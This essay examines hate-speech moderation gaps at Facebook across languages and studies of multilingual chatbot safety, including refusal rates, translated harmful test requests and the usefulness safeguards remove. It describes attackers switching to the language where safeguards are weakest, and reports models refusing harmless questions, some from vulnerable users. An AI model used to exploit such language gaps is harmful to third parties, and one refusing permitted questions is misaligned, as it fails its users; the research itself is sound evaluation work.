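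Amnesty International's *Myanmar* went further and concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the harm because its algorithms promoted posts that incited hatred. Showing contribution requires less than showing that the violence would not otherwise have happened. But under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to a harm should help to put it right, and Amnesty argued that Meta owed the survivors a remedy.

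The case for better moderation does not depend on proving that Facebook posts caused the violence in Myanmar. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024) criticises most accounts of Myanmar for looking only at posts that vilify the victims, yet accepts that such posts warrant action whatever their effect. Facebook's neglect of Myanmar is well documented. ThePrint, citing Amnesty's investigation, reports that in April 2018 the company had five Burmese speakers moderating posts for Myanmar's 18 million users, or one for every 3.6 million. By late 2021 it had a team of more than 100 Burmese speakers for an estimated 28.7 million users, or about one for every 287,000.

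The larger team seems to have helped. Crisis Group found that Facebook moved quickly to remove pages linked to the army after the February 2021 coup, partly because of its earlier experience. But that October, a video of an army supporter threatening opponents with death drew more than 56,000 views.

The evidence that posts caused violence is weaker for Ethiopia. The Council on Foreign Relations describes an activist with more than 120,000 followers who called on people in October 2021 to take up arms against Tigrayans, including their own neighbours. Meta reported that it had acted on more than 92,000 posts in Ethiopia between May and October that year, but this figure does not measure how many it missed. Together with the leaked audit, this evidence shows that dangerous posts circulated where Facebook knew its protection was weak, but not how many attacks those posts caused.

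### Arabic speakers and both kinds of error

The Associated Press' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* describes Facebook leaving up harmful Arabic posts and removing harmless ones, even though Arabic was its third most common language. Arabic has about 30 dialects, and most of the Arabic moderators were Moroccans who struggled with other dialects and sometimes relied on Google Translate. Moderators who don't understand Iraqi slang, for example, may miss threats or mistake jokes for threats.

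The best figures concern over-restriction. The Associated Press says that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the posts they flagged as terrorist content were harmless, since flagging 77% of all harmless posts would have made the platform unusable. Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. In May 2021, during the war in Gaza, Instagram briefly blocked a hashtag naming the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem because the company had confused the mosque with a terrorist group.

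Under-protection is harder to measure, but the documents suggest that one cause was moderators' tendency to wait for takedown requests instead of looking for harmful posts themselves. Removals therefore depended partly on who complained. Supporters of the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad reported his opponents' posts in large numbers, and Israeli security agencies sent thousands of orders to remove Palestinian posts and accounts. People under attack without such organised backing got less protection from the same moderators.

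A different threshold would have reduced either wrongful removals or missed violations while increasing the other, so Facebook needed moderators who knew the dialects. One internal report recommended hiring them from less-represented countries and giving them only posts they could understand.

Cost-cutting may have hurt small language communities in a less obvious way. In May 2019 Facebook decided to close some hate-speech reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the issue was not severe. It wanted to save reviewers' time with good reason, since three-quarters of the reports they checked did not involve a violation. But a post in a language with few speakers rarely reaches a large audience, however dangerous it is to the people it names. The rule therefore probably dismissed a larger share of reports about posts in those languages, even though it treated all languages the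 same.

### Extra review for prominent accounts

Facebook had a safeguard against wrongful takedowns, but it helped influential people most. Through its cross-check programme, the company sent posts by selected politicians, celebrities, journalists and business partners for further review before enforcing its rules against them. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

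There is a reasonable case for some of this, because a mistaken takedown of a journalist's report deprives all her readers of it, and governments may try to silence her by complaining about her posts. But the harm from a dangerous post also grows with its audience, and posts under cross-check often stayed up while awaiting review. In December 2022 the Oversight Board reported that decisions took more than five days on average, and judged that the programme mainly served business interests. It told Meta to prioritise speech that matters for human rights, and Meta accepted most of its recommendations at least in part.

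Extra review would have prevented more mistakes if the company had directed it to the languages with the most errors. If a second reviewer were always right, checking 100 takedowns would save 10 harmless posts where the first reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and 77 at the error rate the Arabic figure suggests. Influence is a poor guide to who needs this help. Zhang met a similar preference for influential people when she proposed banning the personal accounts of people who repeatedly created fake pages. According to Kissane, policy staff were uncomfortable about acting against people connected to high-profile accounts.

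### Country rankings in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and moderate less, under the slogan "more speech, fewer mistakes". It kept its rules against the most dangerous misinformation. The change was meant to reduce over-restriction everywhere, but its effects can differ between countries. A test in Myanmar gives some idea of the protection that remains there.

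*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) covers 232 Facebook posts, found between August 2025 and July 2026, that researchers judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restriction. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Over half of the posts disappeared within a month without any action by the researchers, who then reported the rest and appealed when Facebook rejected their reports. Few more came down, and more than a third of the 232 stayed up.

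This figure is not comparable with the internal estimates of 5% or less, though it looks much better. The researchers chose posts they could find by searching, and could not tell whether Facebook or the author had deleted the ones that disappeared. They also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the results. Facebook rejected reports at such regular intervals that the researchers suspected it was rejecting some automatically when a deadline passed, though they could not confirm this.

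Meta still ranks countries twice a year by their risk of offline violence, in what it now calls the Integrity Country Prioritization Index. In late 2025, it asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it extends Community Notes to the rest of the world. Community Notes replaced Meta's fact-checking in the United States. Users write the notes, and Meta publishes one when enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

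A high-risk country might therefore get fewer new features, for its own protection. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Oversight Board advised against introducing the notes in countries at war or in crisis, where armed groups could manipulate the ratings. It also told Meta to delay them where the company could not handle the local languages, and to give more weight to harm the notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. Withholding the notes protects people only if something else deals with false posts, but the Board cited reports that Meta had renewed its contracts with fact-checkers abroad for 2026 with less money.

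The Board also asked to see Meta's risk criteria every six months, with evidence of how the company applied them to each country. Meta agreed only in part, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated in June. It promised to keep the Board informed about any criteria it used, but left the form and content of its reports for later discussion.

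## Chatbot safeguards in English and in other languages

Facebook had to build a separate hate-speech classifier for each language. Chatbot developers rely more on a single model that works in many languages. They teach it, largely in English, to refuse harmful requests, and hope it will also refuse them in other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, reports that studies in 2023 found much weaker refusals in low-resource languages. The evidence from 2026 is less uniform, and some models now give unsafe answers most often in English.

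### Sixteen models in ten languages

The main evidence for this comes from a Stanford University study published in May, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 16 commercial models, mostly each company's smaller and cheaper ones. They used 315 requests from the MultiJail collection, almost all of them harmful, in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most models ran at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million answers. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded each answer from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (step-by-step help), and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

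| Family | Configurations | Unsafe answers, from safest to least safe configuration | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Among the other 39, GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier studies would have predicted. The count of 22 slightly overstates how broad the pattern is, because four settings of one model usually behave alike. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English was least safe for 6 of 16.

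The result came mainly from Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was widest in the versions that answer without reasoning first, where 35.4% of answers were unsafe in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's reversal involved far fewer answers, since only about 3% of its configurations' answers were unsafe across all ten languages.

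These results do not show that Bengali speakers are well protected. Grok's 12.3% in Bengali is higher than the overall average of any configuration from the other four families. For users of these 16 models, the company often mattered more than the language.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A failure rate on its own doesn't tell a developer what to fix. A model that gives unsafe answers to a tenth of Swahili requests may be weak in every language, or weak in Swahili generally, or safe in Swahili except on a few requests. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the pupil is a model configuration, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. The formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

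P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The first pair of terms describes the model. θ is its general robustness, and δ adjusts this for how well that model does in a particular language. The other three describe the difficulty of the task. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language across all requests, and τ is a gap specific to one request in one language. α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%.

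Suppose a model has a robustness of 2 and faces a request of difficulty 0, with α at 1 and δ at 0. In English it answers safely 88% of the time. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the safe response rate falls to 82%. If this request also has a specific gap of 2 in Swahili, the rate falls to 38%. More safety training in Swahili might reverse the first drop, but to reverse the second, the developer would need to find this particular request and fix the model's response to it.

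The data alone aren't enough to estimate these terms separately, because adding 1 to a language's general difficulty and subtracting 1 from every specific gap in that language would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the three language terms to zero in English. They also picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, held the specific gaps for those requests close to zero, and assumed that most of the other gaps were small.

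How well this works depends on the 40 requests. In simulations where half of all requests had gaps and every gap ran in the same direction, 60% of the requests the method picked had gaps. In simulations built to resemble the real data, the share was at most 27%. The individual values of τ are therefore estimates that could shift with a different choice of requests. The English reversal is much more reliable, because it already appears in the raw failure rates. When the researchers refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the reference, English also remained least safe for 19 to 22 configurations.

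A request's language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ. The largest gaps tended to involve theft or weapons, and gaps on abstract subjects such as discrimination were usually smaller. Javanese had the largest share of requests that were harder than in English (44%), followed by Swahili (34%), and the other seven ranged from 17% to 27%.

Some of these gaps came from faults in the test. The Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car asked how to warm one up, and it had one of the largest gaps in the study. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable translation problems in 11% of the requests they checked. Bad translations account for some extreme cases, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. In 12 of 30 well-translated requests with large gaps, native speakers thought the idea itself did not carry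 over to their culture. One was for an American politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

When the researchers hid every result for one language, their formula could still pick out the safe answer from a pair of safe and unsafe answers in that language 87.5% of the time. The specific gaps contributed nothing to this, because estimating them requires results from that language. A developer that has never tested Twi could therefore make a reasonable guess at which requests are risky in general, but would miss the ones that are risky only in Twi.

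### Incomprehension, judging errors and a second set of requests

Some of Grok's apparent safety outside English might have come from not understanding the requests. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check Grok's English, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese answers for signs of this, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the question. These signs were most common in Javanese, where they appeared in 4% of answers. Removing those answers raised the unsafe share in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, and the share changed less in the other languages.

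This rules out the most basic failures of understanding. But the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, so a model that refused because it recognised one alarming word in a Bengali sentence would have passed. Since almost all the requests were harmful, the study also couldn't distinguish a model that is careful in Bengali from one that refuses nearly every Bengali request.

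To check the grading, two of the authors scored 300 answers, with help from native speakers for three languages and Google Translate for most of the others. Their judgments of whether an answer was safe matched GPT-5.2's 93% and 97% of the time. Two other AI models also graded 9,450 answers. The three models disagreed on 16% of the Javanese answers and 9.5% of the English ones. With Claude as the judge, the unsafe share rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration and from 2.8% to 3.6% for one DeepSeek configuration. Grading errors of this size could not produce Grok's gap of nearly ten points between English and Bengali, but they could easily change which language has the highest unsafe share for a model that gives unsafe answers only 3% of the time.

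The researchers then repeated the test with requests from another collection, XSafety. English was again least safe for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail's requests, but which companies' models show it depends partly on the requests used, and is less fixed than the first results suggested.

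Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes the reversal. The requests in both collections were written in English and may work better untranslated. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT and Gemini models received the same MultiJail requests as Grok and were never least safe in English. Companies may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and caution, but outsiders can't confirm this from the answers alone.

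### Small open models and the languages of Africa

Studies of smaller models that anyone can download still find much weaker safeguards in languages that are less common on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three such models in 23 languages, grouped by how much of the web is in each. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They rarely refused harmless requests in any group, so extra caution on other subjects did not make up for the weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.5% in high-resource languages to 70.3% in low-resource ones for Google's Gemma, and from 85.6% to 28.8% for Alibaba's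 Qwen.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines how small open models represent requests internally, rather than how they answer them. A model represents each request as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English requests and for harmless ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as the model's English refusal signal. They then did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and calculated how much of the English signal was present.

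It was less than 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language they tabulate. The exception was Swahili in Meta's Llama, at 27%. Native speakers had also rewritten the requests to fit local idiom and culture, but the signal was about as weak for these versions as for the literal translations.

This is good evidence that the English training did not carry over to Twi in the same form. It doesn't show how often the models would have helped with a harmful request in Twi, since they might refuse through a different internal mechanism.

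Treating every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe can greatly overstate how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, refused only 32.5% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same model in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, but counted unsafe answers instead of refusals. It found none among 75 answers in English and 35 among 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. The Swahili rate was 10.7%, far below the roughly two-thirds that the refusal rate would imply if every other answer were unsafe.

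Both studies find the model less safe outside English, but a developer would judge the problem much more urgent from one than from the other. A weak model often gives vague, irrelevant or incoherent replies, which aren't refusals but are of little use to a criminal. The two studies also used different requests, and the small AI judge in the second may have missed some harmful answers in Yoruba. The second study's English result is also less reassuring than it looks, because with only 75 requests, a model that failed 3% of the time would have a one-in-ten chance of showing no failures.

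### Twelve languages of South Asia

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, whose South Asian tests found both needless refusals and unsafe answers, also measured whether a model treats the same request alike in every language. They classified each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The answers to all 12 versions of a request received the same classification only 12.8% of the time.

That sounds worse than it is, because a single odd result out of 12 breaks the agreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of falling in the request's usual group, all 12 would fall in it only about 12% of the time. The measure also counts a switch from a refusal to an ambiguous answer as a disagreement, even when neither would hurt anyone. The breakdown by language is more informative. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers, while Hindi and Marathi, which have more digital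 text, had more safe ones.

In the South Asian study, Grok-3 had the lowest share of unsafe answers of the ten models, at just under 1%, whereas the Grok models in the Stanford study had the highest. The Stanford study tested later versions, so the model may have changed. The requests were also very different. Only about a tenth of those in the South Asian study asked for harmful instructions, a quarter were harmless, and many of the rest concerned caste, religion or politics. A model that discusses caste responsibly may still explain how to commit a crime. The South Asian study also cut answers off at 200 tokens (fragments of words), which may have left less room for dangerous detail.

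A developer choosing between these studies should therefore look for one that tests its own model on the requests it is worried about and measures something close to the harm itself. No such study exists for most developers and most languages. Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions.

### What a developer and government institutes report

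Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for harmful requests across 16 subjects and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the one used on the company's website. Anthropic ran the tests without the extra monitoring it uses in its products. The company pools the languages, as it does in its suicide and self-harm results, but the pooled rate still limits how poor the result for any one language could be.

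If each language had the same number of requests and every failure on the website had been in Hindi, the model would still have responded harmlessly to 96.7% of the Hindi requests. Without the system prompt, the equivalent figure is 62.7%, so the model could have a serious weakness in one language that the total doesn't show. Neither figure covers languages outside the seven, and none of the seven is low-resource in the classification that Aziz and colleagues use.

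Government institutes have published more detail by language, though for older models. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, people who knew each language judged answers from two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English.

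Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. On requests designed to get round the safeguards, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili). A shortage of digital text can't be the cause in Japanese, at least. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. In Cantonese, the models were about as likely to fail where they had succeeded in English as to succeed where they had failed.

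The exercise also showed that AI judges can be unreliable. The judge disagreed with human annotators about 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The Stanford study's newer judge did much better in that study's own checks, but a developer that uses an AI judge in a language its staff can't read has no easy way to find out whether the judge is reliable.

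Even human judges need a shared idea of what counts as harmful. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in a T. S. Eliot poem, but that copyright had expired in Canada. Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and was best able to spot a badly designed Kiswahili test, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that it chose neither the models nor the measures.

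### The weakest-language argument

These gaps matter even to people who never use the neglected languages. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time in language A, 98% in B and 70% in C. A fraudster who can ask in any of the three will do best in C, where 30 of every 100 requests succeed. Raising the refusal rate in A to 99.9% wouldn't change that, but raising the rate in C to 90% would cut the number to 10. Once the rate in C passes 98%, B becomes the weakest language and the developer should work on it next.

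If an attacker can choose the language, safeguards protect potential victims only as well as they work in the language with the lowest refusal rate. A developer that cares only about the total number of victims should therefore improve that language first. Maximin gives the same priority to the worst-off group, but this argument doesn't depend on any view about fairness.

The argument needs qualifying, because many people who ask for harmful help will only ever use their own language. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful requests, 900 come from people who use only A and 100 from people who have switched to C. The first group gets 9 answers and the second gets 30. Raising A's refusal rate from 99% to 99.5% would prevent 4.5 of these 39 harmful answers, so improving safeguards in the best language does help. Still, the tenth of requests made in C accounts for more than three-quarters of the harmful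 answers, and people who bother to switch are probably more determined.

An answer in C may also be less useful, because models write more nonsense in low-resource languages. If only one in 30 of the answers in C is usable, the fraudster gets one usable answer per 100 requests in C and two in B, so safeguards are weakest in B in practice. Developers should not rely on this for long, because the same refusal rate becomes more dangerous as models improve in C.

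Average refusal rates can also overstate the protection. The Stanford study found that gaps are often specific to one request in one language. If a chatbot's safeguards fail on a tenth of requests in each of two languages, and the two tenths don't overlap, the refusal rate is 90% in both, but a fifth of all requests will succeed in one language or the other. A developer that wants to protect third parties therefore needs to compare languages request by request.

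The argument does not always favour low-resource languages. In the Stanford figures for Grok, safeguards were weakest in English among the ten languages, so xAI would have protected third parties best by starting with English. The argument supports strong protection in every language, including English, which has the most speakers and the largest safety budget.

### Why it does not settle how to protect users

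Someone in a suicidal crisis writes in the language she knows rather than looking for the one with the weakest safeguard, so better safeguards in other languages do not help her. Here the developer has to look at the rate for every language, not only the lowest, because each language has its own users and harms.

Suppose the rates of 99%, 98% and 70% now describe how often the model properly handles a conversation about self-harm. Each year it has 1,000,000 such conversations in A, 100,000 in B and 10,000 in C. The developer can afford one of two improvements. This table compares how each would affect users with what it would achieve if the same rates described how often the model refuses requests to harm others.

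| Improvement | Requests that succeed for someone who can choose the language, per 100 | Self-harm conversations handled badly, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15,000 |
| A from 99% to 99.5% | 30 | 10,000 |
| C from 70% to 99% | 2 | 12,100 |

The improvement to C is much better for third parties. For users, the improvement to A prevents 5,000 badly handled conversations and the improvement to C prevents 2,900. Someone who wants to minimise harm to users would choose A, while someone who wants a protection floor of 95% would choose C, where each conversation is 30 times as likely to go wrong as in A. Nagel's example of the two children raises the same disagreement, and the weakest-language argument is not relevant to it.

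It may help speakers of C indirectly. Zhang and colleagues found that configurations which refused one type of harmful request usually refused the others as well, although the pattern was weaker in XSafety. If a single ability is responsible, training a model to refuse fraud requests in C could also make it more careful about self-harm in C. But the finding comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that training one of them on fraud would have this effect. Someone in crisis also needs a considerate reply and a helpline in her language, and a developer wouldn't provide either just to stop a fraudster.

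The argument can even work against speakers of C, because refusing almost every sensitive question in that language would protect third parties just as well as refusing only the harmful ones.

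## The usefulness that safeguards take away in different languages

A chatbot can let its user down by refusing a harmless question or, less noticeably, by answering but leaving out part of what she needed. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both kinds of loss and find out whether they fall equally on speakers of different languages. They conclude that people using other languages consistently lose more than people using English. Their tables clearly support this for two of the four models they tested.

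### Safety cost and marginal cost

The researchers asked a safety-trained model and a counterpart without refusal behaviour the same harmless questions, and an AI judge compared how helpful the two answers were. The safety cost in a language is the share of questions for which the judge prefers the counterpart's answer, with a tie counting as half. The marginal safety cost is the safety cost in that language minus the safety cost in English.

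In an invented example with 100 questions, the counterpart wins 15 comparisons in English, ties 20 and loses 65, so the safety cost is 25%. In language B it wins 35, ties 20 and loses 45, so the cost is 45% and the marginal cost is 20 points. The study's actual scoring also gives more weight to clear wins than to narrow ones. A cost of 50% would mean that the two models were equally helpful overall. Speakers of B still get a better answer from the safety-trained model more often than a worse one, but its advantage is much smaller than in English.

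A model that writes poor Thai will give worse answers in Thai with or without safeguards, and comparing versions of the same model with and without them cancels out most of that weakness. Other work often mixes the effects of safeguards with those of weak language skills. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that speakers of low-resource languages get chatbots that are both more dangerous and less useful. Its main figure for usefulness, taken from a 2024 study, is a fall of about 20 points in how well GPT-4 followed instructions, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the fall was due to safeguards.

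Yoon and his co-authors tested four open models in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They took 100 questions from each of three sets of harmless questions that sound risky, for a total of 1,800 test items across the six languages. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). OR-Bench covers a wider range of sensitive subjects, and OR-Bench-Hard has the most borderline questions. To measure protection, the researchers counted unsafe answers to the harmful MultiJail requests that the Stanford study also used.

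| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Marginal cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Safeguards reduced the usefulness of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 more in all five other languages than in English. With Qwen3, English speakers lost the most, although another set of Qwen3 figures in the paper, apparently from the model's reasoning mode, shows an average gap of only about one point.

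### Three patterns

The researchers call the first pattern a double penalty, meaning weaker protection and a greater loss of usefulness. Llama-3.3 gave unsafe answers to 15.2% of harmful requests in Arabic and 7.9% in English, and its safeguards also reduced its usefulness by 4.6 points more in Arabic. In the paper's tables, only nine of the 20 combinations of model and language show this pattern, although Yoon and colleagues say that most of the non-English results do.

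Even some of those nine are doubtful. The study measures protection by how many fewer unsafe answers a model gives than its counterpart. By that measure, Qwen2.5 protects Thai speakers less than English speakers, even though it gave unsafe answers less often in Thai (3.2%) than in English (6.7%), because its counterpart was also safer in Thai. Weaker protection and a greater loss of usefulness were also rarely both large in the same language. Llama-3.3's unsafe rate in Vietnamese was double its rate in English, but its loss of usefulness was only 1.8 points greater. Gemma-3 lost 20.1 points more usefulness in Vietnamese than in English, while the difference in protection came to about five unsafe answers in 315.

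In the second pattern, safeguards take away little usefulness because they did not engage. Qwen3 lost 13.6 points less usefulness to safeguards in Korean than in English, but it also gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 6.7% in English. The smaller loss was therefore not necessarily good for Korean speakers. This explanation works less well for Thai, where the loss was 12.4 points smaller than in English but the unsafe rate was the same. The safeguard may have been better calibrated in Thai.

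In the third pattern, safeguards take away more usefulness than in English, even where protection matches English. Arabic shows this better than Chinese, the researchers' example. Chinese lost more usefulness than English in only two of the four models. In one of these, Qwen2.5, the gap was just as large on ordinary questions as on risky-sounding ones, so caution about sensitive subjects can't be the main explanation. In Arabic, Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of harmful requests, less than half the English rate. The loss of usefulness in Arabic was 12.9 points above English on risky-sounding questions and 4.9 points below it on ordinary ones. Arabic speakers had the stronger protection that some people would want for a vulnerable group, but got less helpful answers to risky-sounding questions.

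### What refusal counts miss

On the hardest questions, refusals account for most of the loss. Gemma-3 refused 22 of the 100 OR-Bench-Hard questions in English and 53 in Vietnamese, and its safety cost rose from 24% to 54%. On XSTest, however, its safety cost was 21.0% in English and 38.2% in Korean, even though it refused 15 questions in English and only 11 in Korean. A developer that counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that Korean speakers were slightly better off.

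When both models had answered, the researchers asked another AI model to classify the judge's reasons for preferring one answer. Most often, the preferred answer had more practical steps or covered the topic more fully. Asked how to test security cameras, for instance, the safety-trained Qwen2.5 listed ten checks and its counterpart fourteen, and the judge slightly preferred the longer list. Safety training probably didn't remove those four checks, since the same model can produce lists of different lengths on different days. The averages are more convincing. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the gap between the safety-trained model and its counterpart fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5, so most of it remained.

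Refusals can also be hard to recognise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint exercise by government institutes, found that models tended to avoid saying no directly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem impolite. A test that looks only for blunt refusals will undercount refusals in those languages.

### Translation, the judge and the counterpart

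GPT-4o translated all the questions. Native speakers of Korean and Chinese each checked 50 translations and gave them nearly full marks for keeping the meaning, but the researchers report no such check for Arabic, Vietnamese or Thai. A quarter of the XSTest questions depend on words with two meanings, such as "kill", and some of these must lose their double meaning in translation. Translated English questions are also a poor guide to what people in Bangkok ask.

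The AI judge seems less of a worry. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, one for each language, each compared about 100 pairs of answers. Where both the person and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88–93% of the time. But the judge was told to prefer fuller answers and ignore safety policies, so its verdicts make sense only if the questions are harmless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used an AI judge to re-examine OR-Bench, and that judge classed about 20% of the questions as harmful. One question that Llama-3.3 refused in the safety cost study was about how people had made homemade explosives in past conflicts. Some of the measured loss of usefulness may therefore be sensible caution. This matters more for the size of the loss than for the gaps between languages, because every language had the same questions.

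The counterpart is the weakest part of the design, because removing refusals can change other abilities too. The researchers' best check was to repeat the comparison on 300 ordinary instructions. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared (−0.1 points), as it should if safeguards were the cause, but Gemma-3's fell only to 6.2 points. About a third of Gemma-3's original gap may therefore be unrelated to risky-sounding questions.

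They also trained a pair of small Qwen3 models themselves, identical except that one had safety training in English. English again lost the most usefulness, at 57.9%, against an average of 41.6% in four other languages. This supports the method well, but only in the one model family where English speakers lose most. Nobody has done the same for Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, the models that provide the evidence for a non-English penalty.

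Outsiders can't run this comparison on closed models because they don't have access to versions without safeguards. Anthropic could, since it has a "helpful-only" version of each model during training, but it publishes refusal rates instead. On its website, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and without a system prompt it refused none. These figures pool seven languages, but if each had the same number of requests, the refusal rate on the website was at most 2.4% in any one language. That is very good by the standards of the open models, though refusal rates don't show whether answers are less detailed in Hindi than in English.

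### Harmless questions in other tests

Other studies count only refusals and also find that the burden depends heavily on the model. In the South Asian tests by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o had the lowest refusal rates. English speakers can also be the ones refused more often. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about people from different groups, and the model refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili. Three-fifths of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

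GPT-5.2 seems to have reacted to particular English words, whatever the prompt meant. A filter can make the opposite mistake: *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its open safety filter gave messages higher unsafe scores simply because they were in a non-Latin script. Retraining only partly fixed this. Neither error protects anybody, so developers can correct both without giving up safety.

### Stricter settings for vulnerable people

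Caution towards people who seem vulnerable can leave them worse off. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions paired with a short description of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the user was a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. It refused some of these users answers on subjects including anatomy and women's health. Some refusals cited concern about misleading someone of that background, although the model answered the same questions correctly for others. The model is long out of date and many of the descriptions were caricatures, but a well-meaning developer might use the same reasoning to justify a stricter setting.

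Whether a stricter setting helps a group depends on what the group loses by it. As an invented example, suppose that in every 10,000 messages the setting prevents 5 unsafe answers and blocks 400 harmless ones, and that an unsafe answer does 100 times as much harm as a blocked harmless one. If each blocked harmless answer counts as one unit of harm, the setting prevents 500 units and causes 400, so it is just worth having. For users who are twice as susceptible to unsafe answers, it prevents 1,000 units. But if those users also have nobody else to ask, a blocked answer may harm them three times as much, and the setting would then cause 1,200 units of harm, more than it prevents.

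A person's vulnerability therefore justifies a stricter setting only if it increases the harm from an unsafe answer more than it increases the harm from losing a useful one. Susceptibility usually meets this condition, but a lack of other help may not, because it makes both harms worse. The same calculation applies to adults whom a system mistakes for minors.

Gemma-3's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests was fairly even across all six languages, at between 3.5% and 8.3%, but its safeguards took away about twice as much usefulness outside English as in English. A developer that promises equal protection therefore has to say whether it means equal safety alone or equal usefulness as well.

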